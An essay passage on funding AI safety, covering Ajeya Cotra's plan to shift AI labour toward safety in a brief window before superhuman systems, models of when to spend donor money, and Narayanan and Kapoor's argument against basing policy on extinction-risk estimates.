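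Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool sets a 70% chance that an effect of its AI megaproject is good. Undetected errors would lower that chance, and lowering it to 50% cuts the expected benefit by 43%.

### Cotra's plan for the last months

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024, said she expects a period, perhaps only 12 months long, between AI systems automating AI research and the arrival of systems far beyond human ability. She wants society to shift as much AI labour as possible during that period from improving AI to protecting against it, including through alignment research, defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and tools for negotiation. She would much prefer to stretch the period to ten years or more.

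She says that more than 80% of her organisation's grant money pays salaries, and that in a few years most of it might go to access to AI models or rented chips. One option is to hold billions of dollars until then and spend them very quickly.

Cook and Corlouer's model of when to spend relies on the assumption that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research, so spreading a budget over five years triples its output compared with spending it all in one year. If funders could buy AI labour in bulk and a doubling produced 80% more, spreading the budget would multiply its output by only about 1.3. Saving would then look much better than in the published schedules.

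Cotra also gives reasons why the money might not buy much when it matters. A company with a large lead might keep its best models to itself. The price of computing could soar, so she suggests that funders hold investments that rise with the price of chips. AI systems might also be very good at AI research but poor at everything else she wants from them. The plan fails completely if AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability within weeks.

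Cotra's main worry about the companies' own version of this plan is that they won't redirect enough labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might put only 100 of them on it. Alignment could also prove too hard, but she doesn't think that is the most likely way for the plan to fail.

That is 0.1%, compared with the 5% of compute that Gan assumes at full speed. If the two shares are comparable, the learning formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* puts progress at 57% of normal speed, so halving the hazard would take 14 months instead of eight. The formula assumes that half of progress needs no compute, so the real slowdown could be worse.

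### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, theory or personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the rate of large asteroid impacts by combining observations of small asteroids with physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI progress or loss of control. That leaves personal judgement, and in a forecasting tournament the estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by at least a factor of 100.

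A forecaster's record on other questions isn't enough to show whether their estimates of rare risks can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare risks can therefore appear as accurate as someone who doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who forecast AI risk tend to exaggerate it, because those who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that study it.

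Their objection applies to policy because governments owe an explanation to the people their policies burden, such as companies that could no longer release their models openly. They accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, who are the audience for most of the donor and career models. The objection matters much more for Jones's recommendations. After the correction to his units, the recommended spending in his baseline is zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4%, so it is positive at the experts' median of 3% and zero at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

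Difficulty numbers are in some ways harder to defend than risk numbers. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether the last billion dollars made the difference. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the starting point is also unclear, because companies make AI controllable partly to sell it. If safety work can't be separated from ordinary product development, no one can say how much risk there would be without safety work. But difficulty can at least be roughly compared with that of other research problems, while extinction has no such comparison.

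Modellers can reply that decisions imply such numbers anyway, and that writing them down lets other people dispute them. On Duffy's figures, a donor who gives $1 billion to AI safety instead of to something ten times as good as bednets acts as if the money removes at least 1.5 basis points of risk. On Shulman and Thornley's most conservative figures, a US government that declines to spend $10 billion acts as if the money would remove less than 0.15 of a basis point.

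Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, so they disagree with this reply less than it seems. The reply shows that a government can't avoid taking a position on the number, but it gives no evidence that the position is right. For a donor, a rough guess may still be better than an unexamined one, but a government that wants to restrict what people may build needs a reason those people could accept, and an implied number isn't one.

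Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. Another commenter asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether the policies should also work if the risk is high.
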